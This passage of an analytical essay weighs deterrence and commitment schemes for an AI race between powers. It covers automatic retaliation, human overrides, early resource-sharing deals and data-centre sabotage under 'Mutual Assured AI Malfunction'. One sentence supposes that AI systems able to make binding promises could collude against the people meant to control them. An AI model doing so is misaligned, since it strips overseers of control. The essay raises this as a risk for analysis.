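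The system's defenders said that it made a mistaken launch less likely, although it seems to invite disaster. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which two Soviet veterans said that the system was meant to restrain their own leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is real. An automatic penalty could have the same effect. If B is sure that an attack by A will trigger the penalty, B has less need to respond to the first alarm. But this works only if the system is much less likely to make a mistake than a frightened leader is.

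### Should a person be able to stop it?

After the false alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a malfunction might well cause another false alarm, but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. People can notice problems that a system's designer did not anticipate. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov treated a warning of five American missiles as false, apparently because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five.

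But the 1980 case shows that people often follow the machine. Data directly from satellites and radars showed no attack, yet the officers kept working through their checklists, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees very little. A detailed and convincing assessment from an AI system might be even harder to overrule than a screen of numbers.

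An override also weakens the promise, because a guilty A might escape punishment. Suppose A would gain 50 from an attack, and an automatic contract punishes 90% of attackers and 10% of innocent parties. The stake has to be at least 62.5 to deter an attack, and an innocent A expects to lose 6.25. If a reviewer cancels nine-tenths of the mistaken penalties but also half of the deserved ones, the contract punishes 45% of attackers and 1% of innocent parties. The stake then has to rise to about 114, but an innocent A expects to lose only about 1.1. The override is worth having if A can afford the larger stake.

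A panel seems better suited to control the override than A or B, because A would cancel any penalty against itself and B could demand concessions for canceling a false one. Delaying the penalty would also help. Both June alarms ended within 35 minutes, so a one-hour delay would have kept them from triggering it. An hour's delay does almost no harm when the penalty is confiscating money, but a weapon that has to stop incoming missiles can't wait that long.

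### Deals at other people's expense

A pact that works perfectly for its members can still harm everyone else. In earlier work on blockchain fees, Landis and Schwartzbach studied users who pay an operator to include their transactions in the next block. The first user to deploy a contract could have their own transaction included for free and make the others enter a lottery for the remaining space. Every user benefited, but the operator lost its income.

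Two AI powers could use proofs and locked promises to keep peace with each other while they shut others out. Parity between the United States and China would not stop either from dominating India or Europe. It might even free them to do so, because neither would have to hold back resources to guard against the other. A third country that expected this might attack the data centers of both, or start a secret project of its own. AI systems that could make binding promises to each other might also make deals against the people who are supposed to control them.

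The best reply is that outsiders would probably fare even worse if one power won outright, since they would have nobody to turn to. The scheme also needs neutral countries to arbitrate, inspect and host chips, and in return those countries could demand that the agreement protect them.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for making sharing deals while the outcome of the AI race is still unknown. Suppose that either A or B will eventually control 10,000 units of resources and leave the other with 1. Each values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each side would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a split of 5,000 each.

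As one side pulls ahead, it demands more and the gains from a deal shrink:

| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept an even split as long as A's chance is between about 8% and 92%. Waiting reduces the amount left to divide, on average. If the odds are even today and one side will have a 90% chance next year, that amount will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever side pulls ahead.

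This makes the timing of a parity test important. If a test raised A's chance from 50% to 95% in an afternoon, A would have accepted 5,000 units that morning but would refuse anything less than 6,310 that evening. The rivals should therefore agree on how to share the future before they run their first test, while neither knows whom the result will favor.

The argument depends heavily on how the rivals value resources. If 10,000 units were worth twice as much to A as 5,000, an even gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units and A would slightly prefer it to an even split. Leaders who want to be first above all might prefer the gamble even more. But the example leaves out what both sides would lose in a war, which would make a deal more attractive to them.

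Enforcement is harder, because once A knows that it would win, it wants to break the deal. Forethought suggests that the rivals could grow in step, so that neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating once. Each would need to see what the other is doing, and Forethought concedes that a rival might build the decisive technology in secret. Each could also put AI systems in charge of retaliation, with responses scaled to the size of the violation, or the two could build a joint enforcement force. These systems would be new and largely untested when the rivals had to rely on them.

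The main objection to early deals is that people would settle the distant future before they understood it. Forethought considers safeguards such as expiry dates, limits on how much anyone can sign away, and a future AI model that could cancel an unwise agreement. But if a deal expires, both sides may race to be stronger when the next negotiation starts. A cancellation clause has the same weakness as a human override, because the side that pulls ahead will look for a reason to use it. Forethought is unsure whether a deal between major powers is possible but is "more hopeful than not". A partial deal that guaranteed each side a modest minimum seems like the most sensible start. If each side had an even chance of winning, it would value a guaranteed 100 units as much as the gamble, so even a small guarantee would remove much of the fear of losing.

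### Would proofs calm saboteurs or guide them?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different way to stop a bid for dominance. They expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens them, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would start with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally threaten missile strikes on data centers or wider hostilities. States would have little reason to try for dominance if they all expected this response.

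They argue that this is already the default and requires no treaty. Data centers above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. These arguments are strong for large training sites, but weaker if better algorithms let a rival pull ahead with chips scattered over many ordinary buildings.

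A first-strike contract could also penalize the sabotage that is supposed to deter A. If the contract counted an attack on a data center as a first strike, B would lose its stake for carrying one out. With the earlier numbers, B would lose 2 by committing sabotage, so it would do so whenever it put the risk of domination above 2%. A guaranteed penalty of 10 would raise that threshold to 12%. B would be less likely to attack in a panic, but A could get closer to dominance before B acted. The rivals would have to agree in writing on which kinds of sabotage to tolerate, which few governments would want to do.

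Hendrycks and colleagues expect verification to make the standoff safer. Without it, B might attack a data center that only runs chatbots. They suggest the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, which AIs might one day carry out.

Inspections could help a saboteur, depending on what they reveal. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that parties generally can't promise convincingly not to exploit information once they have it. A register of chips or a visit to a cooling plant would be useful to an attacker. A zero-knowledge proof would reveal much less, though B could learn from a failed one when to attack. Satellites can already find the largest data centers, so inspections would add the most danger for small sites that B doesn't know about.

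Preventing sabotage also takes a much better proof than preventing war, because B has less to lose from sabotage. A proof that reduced B's estimate of the risk to 5% would prevent a war but not the sabotage. A might also be unable to tell whether B had sabotaged it. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage is easier to hide and an ordinary software bug could look like an attack.
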